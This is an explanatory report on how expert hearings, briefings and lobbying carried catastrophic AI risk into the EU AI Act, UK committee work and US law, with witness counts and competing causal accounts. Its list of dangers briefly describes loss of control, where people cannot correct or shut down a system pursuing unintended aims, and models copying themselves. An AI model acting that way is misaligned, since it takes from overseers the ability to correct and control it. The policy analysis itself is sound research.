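# How expert hearings and briefings carried catastrophic AI risk into legislation in the EU, the UK and the US Congress, 2017 to 2024

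## How an expert's warning can reach a law in Brussels, London and Washington

Between 2017 and 2024, AI researchers, company executives and campaigners repeatedly warned lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that advanced AI could cause deaths or disruption on a very large scale. They gave these warnings in formal committee hearings and in private meetings with legislators' staff. The warnings were similar in all three places, but the laws that followed were very different.

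| | What became law | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure |
| US | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, December 2022 | The Department of Homeland Security must assess threats to civilisation and report to Congress; the act never names AI |
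| UK | No AI statute | Developers have no duty; a government institute tests their models if they agree to it |

### What the warnings were about

In this debate "catastrophic risk" means the chance of an event that kills or harms people, or disrupts society, on a very large scale, though speakers differ on how large. Lord Kamall sat on a House of Lords committee that studied large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a later debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, he said the committee's witnesses had used the term to mean about 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. The witnesses thought such an event was possible but unlikely within a few years. Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which contains the 2022 act, sets a far higher threshold, requiring that a global catastrophic risk be able to "significantly harm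 or set back human civilization at the global scale".

"Existential risk" is narrower still. The U.S. Code limits it to outcomes that result in human extinction, while some authors also count a permanent collapse of civilisation. The difference between the two terms matters when tracing influence. A lawmaker can want a law because an AI-assisted attack might kill a thousand people, yet regard extinction as science fiction. If that lawmaker's amendment passes, a witness who warned of extinction doesn't automatically deserve the credit.

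Most of the warnings came down to three dangers:

- **Help with weapons.** A model might talk someone with little training through the steps of making a chemical or biological weapon, which used to take an expert.
- **Large cyberattacks.** A model might find and exploit flaws in software fast enough to knock out hospitals, banks or power grids.
- **Loss of control.** People might be unable to correct or shut down a system that pursues aims its developers never intended.

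All three appear in Recital 110 of the AI Act, in a longer list that also includes disinformation, discrimination and models that copy themselves.

### Brussels: a long route with several doors

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law, a power that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) call a monopoly on policy initiative in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The period before a draft exists is therefore unusually valuable to outsiders, because officials are still deciding what the law should be about. The Commission takes written comments from the public and appoints expert groups, choosing their members. It set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that two-thirds of the members represented industry, and that members soon described industry pressure that led the group to drop the words "red lines"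 and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations.

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council and the European Parliament then worked on it separately. The Council represents the national governments, and its working parties consist of civil servants, whom outsiders mostly reach through a ministry in their own country. The Parliament, which is directly elected, gives each bill to one or more committees. A committee names a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and later negotiates it, and the other political groups name "shadows" to follow the bill. These few members and their assistants are the obvious people to approach with proposed wording.

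Parliament's committees also hold hearings. Each political group appoints a member as coordinator, and the coordinators agree the topic and propose the speakers. Members don't vote on text at a hearing. They change it by tabling amendments, which are well documented. For example, the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion* (2022), dated 3 March 2022, sets 126 amendments by Eva Maydell, who was drafting the industry committee's advice to the lead committees, beside the Commission's wording. One of them adds a new recital on general-purpose AI systems. The document gives the exact date of that wording but not who suggested it, because it doesn't list the people Maydell consulted.

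Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, small teams from both meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to settle the final wording. An outsider can influence these talks only by persuading someone who takes part in them. The negotiators work from a table that sets the three institutions' versions side by side, with a further column for the compromise, and they don't routinely publish it. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018, in *De Capitani v Parliament*, that Parliament could not automatically treat these tables as secret, so researchers can request them. Journalists also often get leaked copies.

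Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act's official text, records Parliament's vote on 13 March 2024 and the Council's decision on 21 May. Under Article 51 in the European Commission's edition, a scientific panel can still alert the Commission to a particular model, and the Commission can then place that model under the strictest rules.

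### London: full records, little power over text

Most British warnings went to select committees, cross-party groups of members of either House of Parliament that examine a department or a subject. A committee opens an inquiry by publishing a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. It then invites some people to give oral evidence, the British name for a hearing. The members decide whom to invite, usually from suggestions by the chair and staff. The committee then publishes a report with recommendations, and by convention the government replies in writing within about two months.

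The UK's record of expert evidence is the best of the three. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety, lists its witnesses and published written evidence, and its footnotes give the numbers of the questions behind its claims. It cites five numbered exchanges for the statement that frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks. Transcripts also show who raised a subject, which summaries leave out. In a transcript that the UK Parliament published from the Lords inquiry, the chair asked Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, to weigh limited risk against existential risk when Blunsom had only introduced himself.

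None of this changes the law, because a select committee cannot legislate. A new statute requires a bill that both Houses pass, and the government controls most of the time in the Commons and sponsors nearly all the bills that succeed. Ministers have to respond to a committee's report but don't have to follow its recommendations. In September 2026, for instance, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

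A warning can influence a government without becoming law. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave evidence to the committee of select committee chairs. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, posted the transcript with a note that Burnham had picked up many of the principles in *Guardrails for growth*, published twelve days before (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), though Byrne is hardly a neutral judge of that. But when asked about an AI bill at the same session, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first.

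Outsiders who want words in a British law have to reach ministers, or members who are amending a bill already in progress. The nearest thing to a British AI provision came as an amendment. In October 2026 the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require tests of their models, wherever the companies are based. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complained that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving about a day for scrutiny. Although it is a cybersecurity measure and came long after the warnings of 2017 to 2024, it is a reminder that a committee inquiry is neither necessary nor sufficient to get text into a bill.

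All-party parliamentary groups are less formal. Members of both Houses with a shared interest form them, and they have no official standing or power to summon anyone. An outside organisation often pays for or runs the secretariat, which picks the speakers together with the group. Parliament's register of officers and outside benefits shows who paid, but finding out what the speakers said depends on whether the group wrote it up.

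### Washington: hearings, votes and the defence bill

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills die in committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, and the chair's staff invite most of the witnesses. The minority party normally gets to invite at least one, and the rules of both chambers let it demand a day for its own witnesses. Each witness files written testimony, speaks for about five minutes and takes questions, often with more in writing afterwards. All of this goes into a published record, though the printed volume can take months or longer to appear. Many hearings are about a topic, such as AI, rather than a bill.

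The committee works on the bill's text at a separate meeting, the markup, where members propose amendments and vote. If they approve the bill, they usually send it on with a committee report that explains its purpose section by section. Courts and agencies sometimes read these reports to work out what Congress meant, but the reports are not binding. They are useful to historians because a committee that acted on a witness's warning may mention the hearing there.

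The bill still needs approval from both chambers and the president, and time for floor debate is scarce. Sponsors therefore try to attach it to a bill that is certain to pass, usually the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Leaders of the armed services committees decide in private which unrelated bills to include, bargaining with the committees that cover those subjects. A measure can become law this way without its own hearing or a separate vote in either chamber.

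An editorial note in the U.S. Code lists the same provisions as part of both the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 and the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. Negotiators bargain over the defence act in private, and the record they leave is mostly the final text and a short explanatory statement.

### What a briefing leaves behind

Briefings and roundtables happen in all three capitals. A legislator, think tank or company hosts them and chooses whom to invite. There is usually no transcript and often no public list of attendees. Since 2019, however, the European Parliament has required rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. An entry typically gives a date, a name and a few words on the subject. Events are also occasionally recorded. The Commission's example of a banned manipulative system, an inaudible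 sound that pushes truck drivers to work too long, is on the public record partly because an academic workshop put an official's talk on YouTube, where Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it.

The evidence is skewed toward hearings because they leave transcripts. Anyone who searches for the origin of a clause will find the hearings but mostly miss the private conversation in which somebody handed over a draft. A missing record of a briefing is very weak evidence that no briefing took place, and a participant's later boast about one is hard to check.

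### Where in a law the words land

The warnings left traces in four kinds of legal text, which differ a lot in force.

The **articles** of an EU law, like the sections of an American one, set out its legally binding duties. Article 55 of the AI Act, in the edition run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

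A **recital** is one of the numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles and give the reasons for them. Under the *Joint Practical Guide*, the drafting manual that the EU institutions share, recitals "shall not contain normative provisions", so nobody can break one. But judges turn to recitals to establish a law's purpose when its wording is ambiguous, as the explanatory notes to Britain's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe. The AI Act's wording is broad. Article 3 defines systemic risk through harm to things like public health, safety and "society as a whole", without mentioning weapons or loss of control. Recital 110 mentions both. Whoever got them into the recital influenced how people will read the Act's duty on systemic risk, though this is a smaller achievement than creating the duty.

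A **definition** fixes what a term means for the rest of the law. The *Joint Practical Guide* forbids putting duties in definitions, and its example of bad drafting is a definition of "complaint" about a ship's safety that also bans revealing who complained. A definition can still determine who the duties apply to. The AI Act's strictest rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 ties to the most advanced models. Loosening or tightening that definition changes which companies are covered, even if the duties in Article 55 stay the same.

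A **reporting duty** requires someone to submit written information. In the EU, the developer reports incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The American duty falls on the government and does not limit what AI companies may build. The Secretary of Homeland Security had one year from 23 December 2022 to send Congress a report on global catastrophic risk, and must send another every ten years.

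## Three accounts of how catastrophic risk reached AI law

People explain how catastrophic risk got into AI law in three ways. One account credits the experts, who told lawmakers about a danger they had missed. Another focuses on how money and access helped particular experts get a hearing. The third holds that ChatGPT and the alarm that followed it were the main cause, and that the hearings mostly recorded a change of mind that was happening anyway. Most people who argue for one account accept parts of the others. The accounts are easier to test separately because they lead to different expectations about what witness lists and drafts should contain.

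### Experts told lawmakers something they did not know

Members of Congress make law on subjects in which they aren't experts, such as health care, farming and national security. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) starts from the observation that legislators rely on outsiders for information, so it matters a great deal who those outsiders are. AI increases this dependence because the technology can change several times while a single bill is going through. Lawmakers can't write a law against a danger they don't know exists, so whoever tells them about it deserves some credit for the law.

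Risto Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that ChatGPT made a known problem with the EU's draft law "politically impossible to ignore" but revealed nothing new about the draft. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by its uses, so software that screens job applicants could face strict rules and a spam filter would not. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit that scheme, since developers can build thousands of products on it and its risks don't show up fully in any one of them. According to Uuk, the institute and other organisations pointed this out in the public consultation of August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT's launch, and national governments in the Council also started working on the gap before the launch.

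Uuk is describing his own employer's success, and according to his author's note he helped shape the provisions. The consultation responses are dated, though, so that part of his account doesn't depend on his word. A bigger difficulty is that any of several harms short of catastrophe was reason enough to close the gap. A model outside the draft's categories can discriminate, leak personal data or leave a small firm liable for a defect in somebody else's product. So Uuk could be right about everything that happened in 2021 and still not have explained why the strictest duties came to target dangers like cyberattacks and biological weapons.

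Political scientists have tested the more general claim that expert information changes what legislatures do. Their largest body of evidence concerns who gets invited to testify. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Government officials made up a quarter of the witnesses, corporations about 9% and think tanks and universities about 8%. They also compared how much "analytical" information each group provided, meaning falsifiable claims about a policy rather than anecdotes. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they measured the share of each witness's words that came from a list associated with reasoning and information-seeking. Officials and researchers scored highest, and unaffiliated citizens and religious groups lowest. The gap is modest, since in an average testimony of 1,923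 words an official uses about 32 more of the listed words than a citizen does. The word count also doesn't measure whether the analysis was correct or whether members of Congress paid attention to it.

Their finding about the stage of a hearing matters more for AI. When a House committee holds an exploratory hearing, with no bill attached, officials and researchers make up a larger share of the witnesses. Once there is a bill, the committee invites more witnesses from a wider mix of groups, and the share from labour unions, trade associations and membership associations grows. Ban and colleagues take this to mean that committees learn about a subject first and work out who will support or oppose a bill later. Many of the AI hearings of 2023 were exploratory, the stage at which expert advice should count for most if the first account is right. But corporations also make up a larger share of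 the witnesses at exploratory hearings.

Committees also need somebody who can tell which experts to call. Congress had its own advisory body on new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, until the new Republican majority in the House cut off its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most, which had asked for 55 of its reports since 1990 (the Small Business Committee had asked for one), with the other committees. After the office closed, the share of the two committees' witnesses who came from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% relative to the other committees, so they did not replace the lost advice with outside experts. The likely explanation is that committees need informed staff to find and prepare good scientific witnesses. The comparison rests on only two committees, and House leaders cut committee staff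 across the board at the same time, so the closure may not explain the whole decline.

Briefings are easier than hearings to study by experiment. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, described one such experiment to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He worked for a caucus in an unnamed Southern state legislature for a couple of years and met about 75 legislators to brief them on 16 real bills. The information was provided at random, so that any difference in legislators' positions would reflect the briefing and not their existing interests. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer studied briefings together with cues from colleagues and group deliberation. These influences can compound, because if members take their cues from the best-informed colleague, informing a few people can shift the positions of many.

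But it matters who does the briefing. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments between 2016 and 2018 in which legislators in two states responded more to a nonpartisan staffer than to a passionate member of the public or to professional lobbyists. The experiments involved state bills on ordinary subjects, so the finding may not carry over to briefings on human extinction. If it does, an adviser on the legislator's own staff has a large advantage over an institute that campaigns on AI risk, which makes it hard to treat expertise and access as separate explanations.

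UK government departments formally accept about 40% of the recommendations that most departmental select committees make, according to LSE Blogs, and nearly 90% of those from the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending. More persuasive witnesses probably don't explain the gap. The accounts committee seeks value for money, so its recommendations often match what the Treasury, a powerful department, already wants. A committee can also raise its acceptance rate by asking for less. The political scientists Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, quoted in the same post, warn that nobody can be confident a recommendation succeeded without knowing whether the government implemented it.

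Burstein (2014), in *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation*, found that advocacy reported in print had "virtually no impact" on policy change in Congress. He then considered hearings a more likely channel, because legislators ask for the information they receive there. Ban and colleagues cite earlier studies in which testimony did affect the content of bills. Experts may also influence the public instead of the committee. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards and provisionally found that academics, rather than politicians, were steering the AI debate. Professors are probably more likely than ministers to write such pieces, so the sample may exaggerate academics' influence.

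The research supports a fairly narrow version of the first account. Information can influence legislators, most plausibly when someone they trust provides it before they have taken a position. None of the research shows that a public warning from a famous scientist has the same effect.

### Money and access decided which experts lawmakers heard

Thousands of people are qualified to talk to legislators about AI, but a typical panel seats only a handful. Supporters of the second account accept that experts influence law, and they focus on who chose the experts legislators heard. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that partisanship and close competition for power give party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what information reaches Congress. There are two versions of this argument about AI, which blame different people.

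One account is that donors who worry about extinction brought catastrophic risk into AI law. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that works on the social effects of automated systems. They criticise effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. They are worried by a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by everyone who might ever live, outweighs any harm to people alive today. They object that the 1% is a collection of personal opinions about something unprecedented, and that putting it into a formula makes speculation look scientific. They also think the argument is politically convenient, because nobody is in favour of extinction,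 so a politician who wants to prevent it seems neutral and can put off harder arguments about rights, power and who pays.

Their most concrete evidence is that in 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, placed Max Katz on Senator Martin Heinrich's staff. Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which senators heard from company heads, researchers and campaigners. If legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, few positions would give an outside funder more influence.

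A placement is evidence of access, but Loi and colleagues don't trace a sentence of any bill to it. The Senate report that followed the forums also doesn't fit their account very well. Civil society groups were almost uniformly negative about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, and their most significant complaint was that it put industry's interests ahead of the public's. If donors focused on extinction risk had captured the process, it would probably have given AI companies more to worry about.

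Loi and colleagues think that fear of extinction suits AI companies because it draws attention to a danger that costs them nothing in the near term. The companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits would no longer matter if humanity went extinct. Companies can then fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding liability for present harms.

The other version blames the companies directly. Vranken wrote *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, while the trilogue talks of autumn 2023 were stuck. Vranken accuses AI companies of asking for regulation in public while fighting any rules on foundation models in private. When Parliament moved to impose such rules in spring 2023, the lobbyists turned to national governments and to the Commission, whose senior officials held most of their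 AI meetings that year with industry. European start-ups helped them. Mistral AI put a former French minister, Cédric O, in charge of its EU relations, and the German firm Aleph Alpha pressed its own government. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules on these models.

In Washington, the account centred on company influence is more about ideas than meetings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, whose 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach examines how the industry influences what senators think AI is and where it is heading, and therefore which rules seem sensible to them, rather than whether companies wrote particular clauses. Witnesses could cast other approaches as unworkable or even anti-American.

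Leach also borrows an argument that the first account's starting point, that lawmakers lack knowledge, isn't neutral. If people believe that only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it, the companies that build it become indispensable advisers, so saying that lawmakers lack knowledge helps industry gain influence over regulation. This is a good argument, and a reason to be wary of witnesses who dwell on how little Congress understands, but it doesn't show that Congress understood more than it seemed to. Leach's judgement that senators absorbed *mis*understandings relies on the view that AI models only copy and predict, which has become very hard to defend.

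The two versions disagree about what the money was for. Donors who fear extinction should want strict, binding duties on the developers of frontier AI, whereas companies should want those duties weak, voluntary or absent. Article 55 of the AI Act therefore looks like a win for the donors (or for the experts of the first account) and a defeat for the companies. But the duties that Vranken describes Parliament proposing in spring 2023 concerned fundamental rights, biased training data and environmental impact. If the companies fought those and accepted duties on weapons and loss of control, the suspicion at AlgorithmWatch that extinction talk suits industry would be much more plausible. Comparing Parliament's list of duties with the final one should show whether that happened.

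### Events did the work, and hearings recorded it

Scientists were warning about advanced AI well before 2017, but legislatures did very little about it. In the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the European Parliament wrote rules for foundation models, the US Senate held a series of hearings and the British government called an international summit. The warnings had hardly changed, so they can't by themselves explain the sudden response. ChatGPT's release is the obvious candidate for the other cause.

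Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems "surprised" EU legislators and started the debate over whether general-purpose AI needed its own laws, or even binding treaties. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Uuk dates the start of the debate to 2021. The dated drafts can settle this disagreement.

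People who make the argument from events usually rely, knowingly or not, on a theory that the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. Kingdon wanted to know why governments suddenly take up some problems after ignoring them for years. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applies the theory to American AI policy and describes its three "streams", which flow more or less independently:

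- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that the government should deal with. A "focusing event" such as a disaster can do this, and so can a worrying statistic or the poor results of an existing programme.
- In the policy stream, loose networks of specialists work on solutions, mostly out of public view. Ideas get refined and become familiar through a process that Kingdon called softening. The survivors tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with prevailing values.
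- In the political stream, the national mood, the activity of interest groups and the make-up of the government decide whether anyone in power wants to act.

Occasionally all three line up, creating a short opportunity that Kingdon called a policy window. A "policy entrepreneur", a person or group willing to put time and reputation into a proposal, must then attach a prepared solution to the problem people are suddenly worried about. If nobody has a solution ready, the window can close without any change in policy.

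Schiff's study provides a baseline from before ChatGPT, when Washington was already paying attention to AI, but mainly as a matter of growth and competition with other countries. It covers 63 AI strategy documents that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. They frequently mentioned ethics, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical, and the solutions were mostly measures such as research funding, better access to data and a larger skilled workforce. Despite many calls for public participation, most concrete recommendations involved experts from industry or government. Schiff thought that advocates who turned their ethical concerns into specific proposals might still find a willing audience.

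ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event, since most are disasters and in this case nothing had gone badly wrong. Legislators could try it for themselves, which probably made arguments about future systems easier to take seriously. But a member of the European Parliament who tried it in early 2023 might just as well have come away worried about homework, copyright or jobs as about catastrophe.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, known as the pause letter, that offered a more frightening interpretation. It asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. No legislature adopted this solution. Almost nobody had done the preparatory work that Kingdon calls softening up. Few lawmakers had heard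 of the idea, and nobody had worked out how to verify or enforce a pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI. The statement contained no proposal. If it had an effect, it was probably in the political stream, because a minister could now mention extinction without losing credibility.

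The British government organised the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for its own purposes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Afterwards Britain had its testing institute but no bill. The summit came too late to affect the European Parliament's position, adopted in June, but a month before the final deal.

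By mid-2025 the window in Washington seems to have closed, at least for a while. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the free-market R Street Institute, looks back at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, when senators and witnesses discussed new regulators, licences and compulsory audits, and calls the debate of that time far more "fear-based". Two years later the fight was over what Congress should do about state AI laws. "Fear-based" is a loaded term, but the account from events explains this change well. If the witnesses' knowledge had been driving the debate, it is hard to see why its effect should have worn off in two years, even as the models became much more capable.

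Events do not deserve all the credit, because experts made some of them. The organisation that published the pause letter also says it pointed out the gap in the EU draft in 2021, so crediting the letter partly credits the same people. Kingdon's theory also leaves plenty of room for experts, since a policy window is useless without a proposal that specialists have prepared. The claim that hearings merely recorded events therefore goes further than Kingdon did.

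A second problem is that the theory explains why lawmakers take up an issue better than it explains the wording of the law. It can help explain why the AI Act got rules on general-purpose AI models in 2023, but not why the drafters chose a particular threshold for those rules or the dangers listed in Recital 110.

The third is timing. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law about three weeks after ChatGPT appeared and months before the letter, the statement or the summit, so none of the four can have done much to get it passed. Its supporters may have had a different event in mind, probably Covid-19. But if any earlier shock counts, the theory can't be proved wrong, because there will always be one to point to.

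### Four questions on which the accounts part

The accounts lead to different expectations on four points that researchers can check, at least partly, in public records.

| | Experts supplied knowledge | Money and access chose the experts | Events did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did lawmakers choose to hear? | Researchers from many institutions, invited while lawmakers were still undecided | Donor version: people whom the same few funders support. Company version: executives and people their firms pay | Whoever the news has just made famous, and few people before November 2022 |
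| Did the advice come before the text? | Yes, and lawmakers change the text soon afterwards | Yes, often in private. Companies step in when a draft threatens them | Perhaps, but lawmakers change the text only after the event, however old the advice |
| Does the wording match? | Ideas specific to the testimony turn up in the law | The law resembles the best-connected submissions, or loses the duties that companies opposed | The law uses phrases that were already everywhere |
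| Can a law pass without a hearing, or fail despite many? | Rarely | Yes to both, through private access or private opposition | Yes to both, depending on the political moment |

Witness lists are the easiest of these records to count and to misread, because a count means little without a baseline. Dye, in a draft paper on academics who testify to Congress, argues that they should make up a larger share of expert witnesses when an issue is new, because think tanks and similar organisations haven't yet produced analysis that busy lawmakers can use. If so, a large number of professors at a 2023 hearing may reflect how new the subject was. Ban and colleagues found that company witnesses are also relatively common at exploratory hearings on any subject. They also found that when the president's party doesn't control the House, its committees call fewer officials and raise the share of think-tank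 and university witnesses by about two percentage points, roughly a fifth above the average. The president's party didn't control the House in 2023 and 2024, so a few extra researchers on its panels could be the result of ordinary partisanship, without any help from a foundation.

Funding has a similar problem. Foundations mostly give money to people who already agree with them, so a witness with a grant might have said the same thing without one. In that case, grants increase the number of people with that view who have time to spend a month on testimony and a year getting to know the staff. Detecting this effect would require knowing which equally qualified people the committee passed over, but published lists include only those who came.

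Timing is better at ruling explanations out than at establishing them. A text written before ChatGPT's release can't have been a response to it. But experts had been giving warnings for so long that some warning precedes every draft, so an earlier warning is not by itself evidence of influence. The evidence is convincing when an outsider identifies a particular defect and suggests a remedy, and lawmakers soon afterwards change that part of the text in that way. Even then, the published dates can mislead, because officials may have settled the matter privately weeks earlier. A well-informed campaigner may also recommend a change because a friend in the ministry has mentioned that it is coming.

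Wording shared by testimony and a bill looks like the strongest evidence of influence, and computers can now search for it. Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, searched American financial legislation, starting with the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 crash, and extending to four major bills. Lerner used a statistical model to sort hearings and bill sections into policy topics, then an alignment algorithm to find passages of testimony that reappear in the bill, even where the surrounding text differs. This gives a reuse rate for each bill and allows comparisons between kinds of witnesses.

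A match between two texts shows that they are related, but not that one influenced the other, since both may copy a third. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, for example, closely follows the OECD's. If a witness had recited the OECD definition to a committee in 2023, the testimony would match the Act almost word for word without having influenced it. Phrases such as "loss of control" are even weaker evidence of influence, because by 2023 they appeared in open letters, company policies, newspaper columns and summit papers. A witness may also copy the legislation, for example by repeating language from a leaked draft.

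If a law's wording doesn't match a submission, that is weak evidence too that the submission had no influence, since professional drafters rewrite almost everything outsiders give them. The best clue is a shared peculiarity, such as an unusual number, an eccentric list or a defect that appeared first in one submission and nowhere else. Scholars use shared mistakes in the same way to work out which medieval manuscript was copied from which, because two scribes seldom make the same odd error independently. Without such a peculiarity, a match needs support from a dated draft or from a participant who had no reason to boast.

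Only the last question compares outcomes, and three jurisdictions with very different procedures are a small sample. A law that passed without a hearing would count against the importance of hearings, but not necessarily against that of experts, who could have briefed the sponsor or written the first draft. Many hearings followed by no law would count against the account that informed legislators act. That result would not distinguish between the other two accounts, because a bill that companies quietly blocked and a bill that failed after public interest faded look much the same from outside. Telling them apart requires evidence of who stopped the bill and when, and whether public interest had already faded by then.

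## Who was invited to speak, and who paid for the advice

Witness lists show whom lawmakers chose to hear, and researchers can count the witnesses without deciding who was right. Leach has already done part of this count for US Senate hearings.

Leach worked from recordings and transcripts of the six "Oversight of AI" hearings, about 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses. Leach tabulated each witness's affiliation and the interest behind it (the technology industry, academia, media, government or civil society), then read the testimony for recurring ideas about AI. Leach settled on three, which were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are building American values into it. Company witnesses put these ideas forward and senators repeated them, often without the original caveats. Leach had no comparison group, such as hearings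 with few executives, so the senators may have held these views before anybody testified. Affiliation is also a poor guide to what a witness will say. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom the table lists as purely academic, told the senators that the technology could have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion.

Leach reports that industry dominated, with "ten of sixteen participants", but the method section and the appendix both give 21 witnesses. Leaving out some of the hearings can't explain the gap, because three hearings had three witnesses and three had four, and no combination adds up to sixteen. A recount from the labels in the appendix gives four possible answers, depending on who counts as industry.

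| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| People Leach labels only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also people with a second label, such as academia | 11 | 52% |
| Also people who used to work in the industry | 13 | 62% |
| Also media companies and their trade associations | 16 | 76% |

The third answer is almost the same proportion as ten in sixteen, so Leach's percentage may be roughly what was intended even though the numbers are wrong. But that answer depends on some odd classifications. The people with two labels include Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and one of the best-known critics of the AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. The former insiders include Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after voting to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Toner and Bengio know the industry well, but counting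 them as its representatives puts them on the wrong side of the argument. A better estimate is that eight or nine of the 21 spoke for technology companies, which makes them the largest group but well short of a majority.

### The same count for Brussels, London and the Senate forums

To make the lists comparable, the next table counts each person once per appearance, under the first current post listed in the record. Trade associations, investors and law firms count as companies, and university research centres count as academics. Risk-focused groups are non-profits that work mainly on preventing catastrophe, such as the Future of Life Institute. Rights groups and unions campaign for citizens, consumers or workers. The last column holds everybody else, including think tanks, officials and people with only a former post in the record, such as Bill Gates.

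| | Places | Companies | Academics | Risk-focused groups | Rights groups and unions | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament hearing, March 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| House of Commons inquiry, opening session, January 2023 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023–24 | 21 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Senate AI Insight Forums, late 2023 | 174 | 76 | 20 | 3 | 32 | 43 |

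The line between rights groups and other non-profits is blurry, so another reader might move a few people between the last two columns. The company column is much more certain.

The Brussels panel was the most balanced. It met on 21 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022), the Swedish edition of the minutes, lists the speakers. Lukas Klingholz came from Bitkom, the German digital industry association, and Sarah Chander from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Catelijne Muller led ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, Andrea Renda worked at a Brussels think tank, and Kilian Gross was a Commission official. The other two were Russell and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, both of whom prominently supported the pause letter a year later.

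Two of the six outside experts on that panel were already known for their concern about catastrophe, and the committees chose them before the subject was fashionable. This counts against the account from events, which predicts few such invitations before November 2022, but the panel is so small that one different choice would change the share by 17 percentage points. Tegmark's institute also had rich backers. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper, so Tegmark's seat could be evidence for either of the first two accounts.

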